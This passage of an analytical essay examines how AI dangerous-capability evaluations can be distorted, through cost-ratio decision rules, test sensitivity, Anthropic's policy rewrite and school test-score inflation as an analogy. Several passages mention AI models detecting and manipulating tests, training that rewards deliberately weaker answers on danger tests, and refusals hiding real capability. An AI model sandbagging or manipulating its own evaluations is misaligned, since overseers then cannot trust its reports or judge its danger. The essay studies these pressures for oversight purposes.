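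The trial could not narrow this down because the core tasks were so hard that few people in either group finished them. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. They calculate that the low completion rates left the trial with only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A more precise estimate might not have settled the matter either, because Anthropic sets its threshold at "significant" assistance without giving a number. Two people could agree that the true effect was 1.4 and still disagree about whether it met the threshold.

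It is also unclear how well the results carry over to a real attacker. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Perhaps the models could not help much with lab work. But 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, so perhaps participants did not know how to get help from the models. The first explanation would apply to an attacker too, while the second would apply only until the attacker got some practice. On the other hand, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as an attacker would.

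*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices at a computer rather than in a laboratory. Ten people without scientific backgrounds worked on written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience did coding tasks. This kind of study can show whether novices get good answers from a model, while a laboratory trial can show whether those answers help them with laboratory work. A company that relies on question sets alone has to assume that novices would get good answers and that the answers would help them in the laboratory.

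Laboratory trials are also slow. Anthropic complained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their own results as a worst-case estimate. A disappointing result for models from mid-2025 becomes weaker evidence with each new release.

### How sure is sure enough?

Ambiguity about whether a model is above a threshold does not have to mean ambiguity about what to do. Suppose a company can release a model either with safeguards or without them, and *p* is the probability, given all the evidence, that the model is above the threshold. There are two possible mistakes:

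- A false alarm: the company adds safeguards to a model that is below the threshold. This costs C_alarm, which covers things like blocked requests, extra computing and delay.
- A false clearance: the company leaves safeguards off a model that is above the threshold. This costs C_clearance, the harm that the safeguards would have prevented, less what they would have cost.

If the company adds safeguards, the chance that it is making a mistake is 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_alarm. If it leaves them off, its expected cost is *p* × C_clearance. Adding safeguards is the cheaper choice when

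(1 − *p*) × C_alarm < *p* × C_clearance

which rearranges to

*p* > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_clearance).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to express either in dollars. The rule simplifies by treating every model above the threshold as equally dangerous and by allowing only two actions, while a real company might also delay the release or limit who gets access.

Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit and a false clearance causes a loss of 50. The company should then add safeguards if the probability that the model is above the threshold exceeds 1/51, or about 2 percent. It should therefore add them even if it is 97 percent sure that the model is below the threshold.

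Now suppose that, before testing, experts think there is a 10 percent chance that the model is above the threshold. The test has a sensitivity of 0.9, which means that it flags 90 percent of the models that are above the threshold, and a specificity of 0.8, which means that it clears 80 percent of those that are below. It is easiest to picture 1,000 such models:

- 100 are above the threshold. The test flags 90 and wrongly clears 10.
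- 900 are below the threshold. The test clears 720 and wrongly flags 180.

The test clears 730 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A model with a "below threshold" result therefore has a 10/730, or 1.4 percent, chance of being dangerous. This is under the 2 percent cut-off, so the result supports release without safeguards.

Suppose instead that sensitivity falls to 0.6, perhaps because the testers benefit from a low score and stop trying sooner. The test now clears 760 models, 40 of them dangerous, so a model that scores below the threshold has a 40/760, or 5.3 percent, probability of being dangerous. The company should then add safeguards, but it could not tell from the "below threshold" result alone that sensitivity had fallen.

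The weaker test is also worse than no test if the company keeps acting on its results. Adding safeguards to all 1,000 models without testing would cost 900 units, one for each model that did not need them. Following the good test costs 680 units: 180 for the false alarms and 500 for the 10 false clearances. Following the weaker test costs 2,180 units: the same 180 for false alarms and 2,000 for the 40 dangerous models it clears, at 50 each. With these numbers, a test needs a sensitivity of at least about 86 percent for a "below threshold" result to justify leaving the safeguards off.

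Hospitals can estimate the sensitivity of a medical test by trying it on patients known to have the disease. Nobody has a collection of models known to be above a biological weapons threshold, so the estimate has to come from the use argument. Each assumption in that argument could let a dangerous model through if it is false. The model might refuse questions that it could answer, the testers might give it poor tools, or it might help with a part of the work that the questions leave out. If reviewers think that each of these problems would hide 5 in every 100 dangerous models, and that they would rarely hide the same ones, these three alone reduce sensitivity to about 85 percent. A company that reports only how consistent a model's scores are when the test is repeated leaves out most of this error.

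By the same arithmetic, the main result of the laboratory trial should barely change anyone's mind. If AI models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would still have failed to detect it about 64 percent of the time. If they had no effect, it would have found no effect about 95 percent of the time. Someone who initially thought a doubling was 10 percent likely should therefore end up at about 7 percent. This estimate is rough, since it ignores the results that leaned towards an effect, and doubling the odds is not the same as crossing Anthropic's threshold. But if the cut-off were anywhere near 2 percent, both 10 and 7 percent would be too high to remove the safeguards.

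Seen this way, Anthropic's decision in 2025 was reasonable even though it never found out whether Opus 4 needed the protections. Its policy required them unless a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold, which set a low cut-off without giving a number. This was practical because, as Anthropic later reported, the ASL-3 safeguards placed a reasonable burden on its operations.

It does not expect that to last. It cites a RAND report that describes the strictest standard for protecting a model's weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. If the loss from a false alarm were 25 units instead of 1, and the loss from a false clearance were still 50, the cut-off would be 33 percent, and a 10 percent chance of danger would no longer justify acting. More capable models could also do more harm, which would lower the cut-off, so its final level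 is unclear. But evidence that justified a minor precaution may well not justify a burdensome one. This is probably also why Anthropic found that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by the whole industry. It could accept the burden for itself on a suspicion, but it was asking its competitors to accept it too.

### Who should set the costs

Kane counts judgements about the value of different outcomes as part of the argument, so someone has to make them openly. The developer is best placed to estimate the harm from a false alarm, since it sees the blocked requests and delayed sales, but most of the people a false clearance would hurt are outside the company.

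*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in government, business, academia and civil society who should set the thresholds. The experts answered in autumn 2024 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They rejected leaving it to AI companies alone (−1.43) and, less firmly, to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They also strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and worried that companies may downplay risks to stay under them (1.44).

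These answers are a good reason not to let a developer choose the cost ratio by itself. They are less helpful on what to do instead, because a panel that includes everyone still needs a way to decide when its members disagree. A sensible arrangement would be for the developer to publish its evidence on the cost of a false alarm and for an outside panel to choose the ratio. The panel should choose it before anyone sees the model's score, because otherwise people who want a particular decision can pick the ratio that produces it.

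One objection is that nobody knows these costs. An epidemic that has not happened has no market price, and estimates of its cost could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. The experts in the survey shared some of this doubt. They agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23), only mildly supported basing risk thresholds on cost-benefit analysis (0.59), and averaged exactly 0 on whether crossing such a threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment.

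A company that releases a model implicitly judges how bad a false clearance is compared with a false alarm, and writing that judgment down as a ratio lets other people dispute it. For example, if the company thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the model is above the threshold and releases it without safeguards anyway, it is acting as if a false clearance were less than 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

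It is also often unnecessary to know the ratio precisely. The company can try a range of values and see where the decision changes. For the invented test above, after a "below threshold" result:

| Cost of a false clearance, if a false alarm costs 1 | Cut-off | Sensitivity 0.9 (1.4% chance of danger) | Sensitivity 0.6 (5.3% chance of danger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | Release without safeguards | Release without safeguards |
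| 50 | 2.0% | Release without safeguards | Add safeguards |
| 100 | 1.0% | Add safeguards | Add safeguards |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Add safeguards | Add safeguards |

The decision to use safeguards changes when a false clearance is 72 times as bad as a false alarm for the better test, and 18 times as bad for the weaker one. Anyone who puts the ratio at 100 or more would use safeguards with either test, so they do not need to decide whether it is 100 or 10,000. At a ratio of 10, they would leave the safeguards off with either test. Between 18 and 72, the decision depends on how good the test is, so the effort should go into finding out whether it catches 60 percent of dangerous models or 90 percent.

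The starting probability is also a guess and deserves the same treatment. With costs of 1 and 50 and the better test, a "below threshold" result supports release only if the chance of danger before testing was under about 14 percent. The example assumed 10 percent, which leaves little room for error. If one reasonable expert on the panel would have put it at 15 percent, the company does not have a strong case for leaving the safeguards off, however carefully it ran the test.

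## Working out who gains from a high score and who from a low one

A test can miss dangerous models much more often when the people running it gain from a low score, even if nobody cheats. To judge how large this effect is likely to be, a reviewer needs to know who gains from each result and what they can do to produce it.

### What stakes do to a measure

In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell set out what is now called Campbell's law. He warned that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was President Nixon's campaign against crime. Police under pressure to show results left some crimes out of the records and classed others as less serious, so the figures could fall whether or not crime did. In one respect this example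 is closer to dangerous capability evaluations than school exams are, because the police wanted a low number.

Goodhart's law is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this observation in 1975, writing about monetary policy. Suppose the models that score best on virology questions have so far also helped novices most. A developer then removes virology papers from its training data, and the next model's score falls by half. The model's usefulness to a novice may fall much less, since some of it came from general skill at planning and explaining. If so, the score is a less reliable guide to the danger than it was before anyone tried to change it.

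In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) cite both laws when they warn that fixed metrics invite gaming. They reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and did not measure how much gaming occurs, but their counts suggest that there are many opportunities for it. In 166 of the benchmarks, the main or only measure is the share of outcomes that pass or fail. They also complain that people treat figures such as refusal rates as real-world outcomes, when a developer might improve the figure without preventing any harm.

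### Two tasks, only one of them measured

Neither law helps much in deciding when a reward does more harm than good. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied that problem in 1991 using a model of a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer cannot measure.

In a simplified version, an evaluation team has 10 working days. It spends *r* days running scheduled tests, which managers can count, and *e* days on elicitation, which they cannot see. The value of the work is *r* × *e*, because neither activity is useful without the other. The team cares about doing good work, so with no bonus it spends five days on each, for a value of 25.

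Now the managers add a bonus worth *b* for each day of scheduled testing, and the team tries to maximise the value of the work plus its bonus. Moving a little time from elicitation to testing changes the value at a rate of *e* − *r* and earns *b*. The team keeps moving time until the two cancel out, which happens when *r* − *e* = *b*. Since *r* + *e* = 10,

*r* = 5 + *b*/2, *e* = 5 − *b*/2, and the value is 25 − *b*²/4.

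| Bonus per day of testing | Days running tests | Days on elicitation | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With the largest bonus, the output that managers can see doubles and the work becomes worthless. A small bonus does little damage.

Bonuses also make people work harder, which this version has left out. If the team works *T* days in total, the value is (*T*² − *b*²)/4. A bonus of 6 therefore raises the value only if it gets the team to work about 11.7 days or more. At 12 days the value is 27, slightly better than with no bonus, while at 11 days it is about 21.

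Holmström and Milgrom's full model also includes noisy measurement and workers who dislike risk. They found that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards for the others should be. If the worker can shift effort freely between tasks and the unmeasured one is essential, a fixed wage can be better than any bonus.

Anthropic's original policy required a full round of evaluations every three months. The company extended the interval to six months in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. The latest round had finished three days late, and Anthropic thought the delay had improved its quality. It also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the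 model to reason step by step. Outsiders could easily check whether Anthropic had met the deadline, but not whether it had tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

### The interests at stake

Schools want high test scores, but a developer that faces costly safeguards wants a low score on dangerous capabilities. The same developer wants high scores on its safeguards and on the commercial benchmarks that customers look at.

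| Who | Which result pays | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Low on dangerous capabilities if a high score brings delay or expense; high on safeguards and commercial benchmarks | The tests, the elicitation, usually the threshold, and what it publishes |
| Staff | Usually the same as for the company if they own shares; safety staff may gain influence from a high capability score | The daily running of the tests, and whether to object |
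| Investors | An early release, so usually the same as for the developer; sometimes a high capability score that advertises a powerful model | Money, and through it some pressure on release dates |
| Paid outside evaluators | A result that keeps the client, though missing a danger would hurt their reputation | Their own tests and conclusions, within the access they get |
| Rival companies | A high capability score for a competitor that would then have to slow down | Their own safeguards and release dates, which competitors can cite as reasons to go ahead |
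| Governments | Low if they want their own industry to move fast; high if they want more control, or want the ability for themselves | Laws, export controls, and classified tests |
| The model | Low, if training has favoured behaviour that leads to release with fewer restrictions | Its answers, and increasingly the code and analysis behind the tests |

These are only pressures, and several parties face more than one. An intelligence agency that judges a model's hacking skill may also want to use that skill. Staff may own shares and still care a great deal about safety. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, as saying that the senior employees who defended its policy are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars. That is a reason to want evidence besides their word, but it doesn't show that they misjudged anything.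 Staff can also be a check on the company. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with its regular-clearance staff and lets them report breaches of the policy anonymously.

Outside evaluators have a conflict of interest when the companies they assess pay them. Anthropic has ruled out reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and says reviewers should not depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success.

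The model itself can distort a result, even if it has no wishes of its own. If training happened to reward weaker answers on anything that looked like a danger test, the score would be too low even if the testers were honest. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee the safety of a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It also expects that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, which would let a model influence far more than its own answers.

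Because a developer wants some numbers low and others high, one report can contain both score deflation and score inflation. Imagine a company that reports three results for a new model:

- 38 percent on hacking tasks, where the threshold is 50. Testers gave the model one attempt at each task, with ordinary tools.
- 96 percent of jailbreaks refused. Most of the jailbreaks were old ones that the safeguards team had already trained the model to resist.
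- 81 percent on a commercial coding benchmark. Engineers spent a month on the set-up and counted the best of several attempts.

The model would have scored 57 percent on hacking with the same effort that went into the coding benchmark, and it would have refused 70 percent of new jailbreaks. Both errors make the model look safer to release, so they don't cancel out. The company could say that the model probably can't do much harm and that the safeguards would stop it anyway, but both claims would be weaker than they looked. The coding result shows how hard the company tries when it wants a high score.

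Developers sometimes report results that hurt their business. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and delayed parts of its release, and Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having shown that the model needed them. But OpenAI lost only several weeks, and Anthropic had the protections ready at a cost it later called reasonable. A company's honesty would be tested harder if crossing a threshold meant losses it could not absorb.

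### Anthropic's rewrite of its policy

Anthropic came to think it had set itself thresholds of that kind. Its policy followed an approach that Holden Karnofsky (2024) recommended to the whole industry in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, delaying the model if necessary to prepare them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

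The commitment always had an exception. GovAI explains that at first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

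The new version promises a delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can greatly speed up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, but has not yet done the same itself. thezvi objects that the list leaves out the most likely case, in which a strong competitor has worse safeguards and Anthropic has no significant lead.

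Neither promise applies if Anthropic concludes that a competitor is close behind and poorly protected, which also gives it a reason to reach that conclusion. A company that used to gain from a low estimate of its own model's abilities may now gain from rating a competitor's model highly.

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research at the same time. The earlier policy had two levels. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. A model reached the upper level, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0 kept only one threshold, which a model reaches if it can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. According to GovAI, this is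 how Anthropic had defined the upper level in practice.

The timing looks bad. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than the company would like. Removing a threshold just as it becomes hard to stay under is what Campbell's law would predict.

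The new threshold may have a more innocent explanation. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, which covered some of the same ground as an affirmative case. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom thezvi quotes, says that staff were discussing a policy like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, long before Opus 4.6, and that drafts close to the final version had been widely visible to staff for at least three months. But Anthropic had already reported the same difficulty with the previous model, Opus 4.5, so we can't tell from the dates alone whether the difficulty influenced the new threshold.

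The remaining threshold is high, requiring a 100 percent speedup in AI progress. thezvi asked two AI models how much Opus 4.6 would have sped up AI progress. Opus 4.6 estimated about 9 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Pro about 30 percent. These estimates are weak evidence, and he suspects the true figure was higher, but he still wants another threshold in between. Anthropic agrees that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

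In April, Anthropic clarified that the threshold means doubling the overall progress of AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling overall progress is probably harder, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers. Anthropic says the clarification did not significantly change the policy, but there was a separate dispute over whether later models met the threshold.

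### The case for lowering the stakes

Anthropic's other justification for the rewrite, according to GovAI, was that the old policy rewarded the company for not declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite, has made this argument at length.

According to Karnofsky, most people understood Anthropic's old policy to require protecting its models from theft by state-backed hackers once they reached the next thresholds. The company's leaders thought models might well reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have such security ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He also thought it would do the public little good, because rivals would carry on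 and most people would think Anthropic was raising a false alarm.

He says this put enormous pressure on the company to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities or that its safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure himself. His admission of this pressure is valuable evidence because it embarrasses his employer, but his assurance that nobody gave in to it is weaker evidence, since he had a strong incentive to believe it and outsiders cannot check.

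Karnofsky doesn't object to all pressure. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak, which took cooperation from many departments with other priorities. That goal was ambitious but turned out to be achievable, but the security goals for later thresholds were so far out of reach that people had little idea how to begin. He compares this to a runner who gets a better 5K time by aiming for a personal record than for the world record.

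Karnofsky also gives a real example of the two-task problem. The policy heavily emphasized protecting model weights, and he worries that Anthropic neglected duller security improvements that would have helped against many other threats. Under version 3.0, the company sets public goals that it considers achievable and describes the risk in reports that do not automatically stop anything. He expects honest reports to be easier to write when an unwelcome conclusion no longer forces the company to stop.

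GovAI is cautiously sympathetic. It thinks Anthropic had three options: keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. The second would have encouraged the company to argue that it was adding little to the overall risk even when it was adding a lot. GovAI prefers the third, partly because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

### The case against

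The critic thezvi writes that the old safety levels existed to make Anthropic either do what it had promised, even if that became expensive, or admit that it had not. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to make a strong argument and decides for itself whether the argument is strong. He says that a company can always convince itself if it matters enough, and that nothing in the new policy prevents a release after a bad result.

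He also passes on an objection from a commenter called aysja, who argues that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure accurately the abilities that would trigger a pause, the experiment in voluntary self-government has failed. Karnofsky treats the pressure on the measurements as a flaw in the policy, while aysja treats it as a reason not to leave the measuring to the company. Both could be right, in which case lower stakes would make the company's reports more honest without making it any more willing to stop.

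The change also matters to people who build evaluations. thezvi points out that many in AI safety supported evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo because their tests could supply the "if" in an if-then commitment. Without the "then", a test can still inform people, but someone has to decide each time whether the result is bad enough to act on. Chris Painter of METR worries about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm, but he welcomes the new emphasis on open risk reporting.

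GovAI argues that a pause would also have been a credible sign to outsiders that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release will not get the same reaction. Karnofsky answers that a pause might one day be the right choice, but that nobody can specify the right conditions in advance. Anthropic has since stated more clearly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

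Some of the anger is about broken promises. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic whom thezvi quotes, says that the company and its staff used the commitments to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Thomas accepts part of this, saying that he and other employees made the early commitments sound firmer than they should have, but he thinks the new policy is better. Habryka also sees problems with the old policy, which he calls unworkable and thinks Anthropic should never have published.

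thezvi also concedes Karnofsky's main point about measurement, that reports which cannot block a release are more likely to be honest and complete. But they still have consequences. A finding of high risk could alarm customers and regulators, and the report might then need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It would be easier for everyone involved if the report found that the risk was low.

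The two sides are worried about different parts of the same calculation. Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed would cost a company 100 units. If it wrongly reports that the model is below the threshold, outsiders have a 10 percent chance of finding out, which would cost it 200. The expected cost of the wrong report is only 20, so the company saves 80 units on average by making it. Anthropic's solution was to reduce the cost of declaring. Once that cost falls below 20, the company has no financial reason to hide the result, but the public also loses whatever protection the original 100 units would have paid for.

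The alternative is to leave the 100 unchanged and raise the chance of getting caught above 50 percent. Outsiders would need enough access to test the model properly themselves. In February, Anthropic said there were no well-established organisations or procedures for outside review of its Risk Reports. GovAI replied that Anthropic could help create them by committing to be a customer.

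## What school testing shows about inflated scores and teaching to the test

In the 1980s, many American states and school districts that had used tests only to monitor pupils began using them to hold teachers and schools accountable. Scores often rose over the next few years. Part of such a rise may reflect learning, and part may be score inflation, meaning that scores rose more than the ability they are meant to measure. The two look the same on the original test, so researchers need a second test to separate them.

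Public doubts grew in 1988, when J. J. Cannell reported that almost every state and most districts described their pupils as above the national average. This became known as the "Lake Wobegon effect", after a fictional town where all the children are above average. It can happen because a test publisher sets the "national average" by testing a sample of pupils once, and schools may compare themselves with that sample for years. If children everywhere learn more, most of them can beat the old average. But Robert Linn and two colleagues found that results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no consequences for pupils or schools, did not support the gains of the late 1980s, and they concluded that the gains were partly spurious.

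### A district that changed its test

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) then looked for score inflation in a single large, poor urban district that they had promised not to name. Until spring 1986, the district used a commercial multiple-choice exam that they call Test C. It then switched to a similar exam, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools, where teachers no longer had any reason to prepare pupils for it.

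The scores are grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is average for a third-grader tested in spring, and each 0.1 is about a month of school.

| Year and test | Maths score of the median school |
|---|---|
| 1986, Test C, as the district's official exam | 4.25 |
| 1987, Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990, Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990, Test C again, with no stakes | 3.83 |

The district's own reports showed a dip in scores and then a full recovery. On the old exam, though, pupils were about four months behind the pupils of 1986. The real gap between the two exams in 1990 was larger than the table shows, because Test C compared pupils with an older national sample. After the researchers corrected for this, the median school scored 3.7 on Test C, about six months lower than on Test B.

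The gap varied greatly between schools. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower. Only five did better on Test C, by about three months at most. A single correction for the whole district would have been badly wrong for some schools.

The most obvious objection is that children don't try as hard on a test that doesn't count. To check for this, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a different version of Test B, also with no stakes, a few weeks after the official exam. The median pupil was at the 78th percentile in maths both times, and the reading and vocabulary results were within two percentile points. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since practice on the official exam could have made up for some loss of effort. The results also suggest that teachers weren't just drilling the exact questions on the official exam,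 because their pupils did equally well on new questions of the same kind. Pupils did worse on a different kind of test. About 750 took both Test B and Test C, and in maths the median pupil was at the 67th percentile on Test B but only the 51st on Test C.

The results for reading were less clear. Scores on Test C fell by four months between 1986 and 1990, much as in maths. But reading scores on Test B never recovered from the switch, and in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both exams. The 1986 reading scores may have been inflated, but this comparison gives little sign that the 1990 scores were. The researchers also wrote a third test, which covered the same content as Test B with different kinds of question. That test did show a gap in reading of about three months, compared with seven in maths.

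### Four ways to raise a score

Some methods of raising scores also raise ability, so it matters which ones teachers used. *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) classifies forms of test preparation by their likely effect on the validity of score gains. The main distinctions are between more or better teaching, shifting effort to tested material, coaching and cheating.

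Supporters of high-stakes tests hope they will lead to more or better teaching, which raises both ability and scores. A school might add an hour of maths a week or replace a bad textbook.

Shifting effort toward tested material has a mixed effect. If a state's maths exam never asks about probability, a teacher might drop the topic and spend the time on fractions. Her pupils get better at fractions, but parents who take the score as a measure of overall maths ability will be misled, because the exam doesn't test what the children no longer learn. Teachers can also shift time between subjects, and earlier work in Chicago by the economist Brian Jacob documented a shift away from untested areas. Blazar and Pollard (2017), in *Does test preparation mean low quality instruction*, note that matching lessons to a test can make teaching better or worse, depending on the test and on how teachers adapt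 to it.

Coaching teaches pupils to exploit incidental features of a test. Imagine an exam that includes this question:

*What is the average of 6, 9 and 12?*

If every year's exam asks for the average of three evenly spaced numbers, the answer is always the middle one, and a teacher who notices this can tell the class to pick it. The pupils will get full marks without knowing what an average is. If another test asks for the average of 6, 7 and 14, they will answer 7 instead of 9.

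Some coaching makes a score more accurate. *Strategies To Improve Student Test Scores*, an undated guide to preparing pupils for South Dakota's state exam, warns that a sum written horizontally rather than vertically can confuse some of them. A child who can add but has never seen that layout would score below her real ability, and ten minutes of practice would fix that. The practice inflates her score if she learns only the exam's layout and can't add numbers set out any other way.

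Cheating, such as changing answers after the exam, raises the score and teaches nothing.

Schools can also change who takes the test, which raises the average without changing any child's score. Researchers have found that some schools under pressure place more pupils in special education, where their scores may not count. Others are more likely to suspend disruptive pupils during the testing period.

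It is hard to tell how much each method contributes. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed teachers about Kentucky's state test in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. The teachers reported both broad changes in their teaching and focused test preparation, but they credited the first gains much more to preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. They had little reason to exaggerate this, since it made their own schools' results look worse. However, Hao et al. (2025) reviewed research on test preparation in *Impact of Test Preparation* and found little evidence of an effect from practice tests and sample questions. They suggest that preparation may work by teaching either knowledge of the subject, which would be a real gain, or thinking skills specific to the test, which mostly would not be.

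### How much of a gain carries over

A simple way to measure inflation is to compare the gain on the high-stakes test with the gain on a no-stakes audit test:

share that carries over = gain on the audit test ÷ gain on the high-stakes test

Both gains have to be in the same units, so researchers usually divide each one by its test's standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. For a sense of scale, an experiment in Tennessee found that third-graders in small classes scored about 0.25 standard deviations higher in reading than those in large ones.

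In this invented school, teachers use all four methods:

| What teachers did | Gain on the state test | Gain on the audit test |
|---|---|---|
| Taught better lessons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moved time from untested to tested topics | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Coached pupils on the exam's quirks | 0.25 | 0 |
| Changed answer sheets | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The share that carries over is 0.15 ÷ 0.60, or 25 percent. In practice, researchers see only the totals. They could work out that three-quarters of the gain did not carry over, but they could not tell whether the school had coached its pupils or cheated.

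Texas is a good real-world example because its test score gains were so large that people called them the "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. The state published the questions after each exam, and the next year's questions looked very similar.

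Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared gains on the state's test, the TAAS, with gains on the national NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the TAAS rose by between 0.31 standard deviations, for white pupils, and 0.49, for the racial or ethnic group that gained most. On NAEP, white pupils gained 0.13 and students of colour gained 0.15. The NAEP gain was therefore 42 percent of the TAAS gain for white pupils (0.13 ÷ 0.31) and about 31 percent for the group with the largest TAAS gain (0.15 ÷ 0.49).

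The Texas system may not have caused even the part of the gain that carried over, because reading scores were rising across the country. White fourth-graders in Texas gained only 0.08 more on NAEP than white fourth-graders nationally, and students of colour gained no more than their peers elsewhere. Subtracting the national rise of 0.05 for white pupils from both Texas gains lowers the share that carried over to 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or 31 percent.

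The inflation also distorted the measured gap between white and minority pupils, which Texas officials said was closing. The reading gap between white and Black fourth-graders shrank substantially on the TAAS but grew slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 it was about twice as large on NAEP as on the TAAS. Klein and colleagues think schools with many poor and minority pupils may have done more test preparation. Another possible cause is saturation, since some pupils were already near the top of the TAAS and had little room to improve. This would have narrowed the gap on the TAAS, but also made the overall gains look smaller than they were.

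Klein and colleagues also tested about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of the researchers' own tests tended to do well on the others, but a school's average on those tests had almost no relationship with its average on the TAAS, the state's test. It would be a mistake to rely on this result because, as Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* points out, the schools were not a representative sample. TAAS maths scores had almost no relationship with poverty in these 20 schools, whereas across all Texas schools, poorer schools clearly scored lower. Klein and colleagues were themselves reluctant to draw conclusions from so few schools.

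### Two tests may measure different things

If only a small share of a gain on a state exam carries over to an audit test, that does not prove inflation when the two tests cover different material. Suppose half the questions on a state maths exam are about fractions, but only a tenth of those on the audit test are. Teachers improve their lessons on fractions, and the proportion of fractions questions that pupils get right rises by 20 percentage points on both tests, with no change on anything else. The state score rises by 10 percentage points and the audit score by 2. If scores on the two tests are equally spread out, only 20 percent of the gain carries over, even though nobody has coached or cheated.

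Whether to call this inflation depends on what people say the score means. The state could truthfully claim that its pupils are better at fractions, but it would be exaggerating if it claimed they were much better at maths. So before calculating the share, someone needs to write down the claim and check that both tests cover it.

Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of the TAAS and NAEP in detail. They noted that a national panel of experts had agreed on what NAEP should cover, and asked how different reading and maths could be in Texas from the rest of the country. That is a fair reply to the claim that content explains the whole gap, since both tests are supposed to measure general skill in reading and maths, but it doesn't show that content explains none of it. The 1991 study is stronger on this point, because its audit test was one that the district itself had chosen and used.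 Even so, its two tests may have differed in ways that outsiders can't check, because the researchers didn't name the tests.

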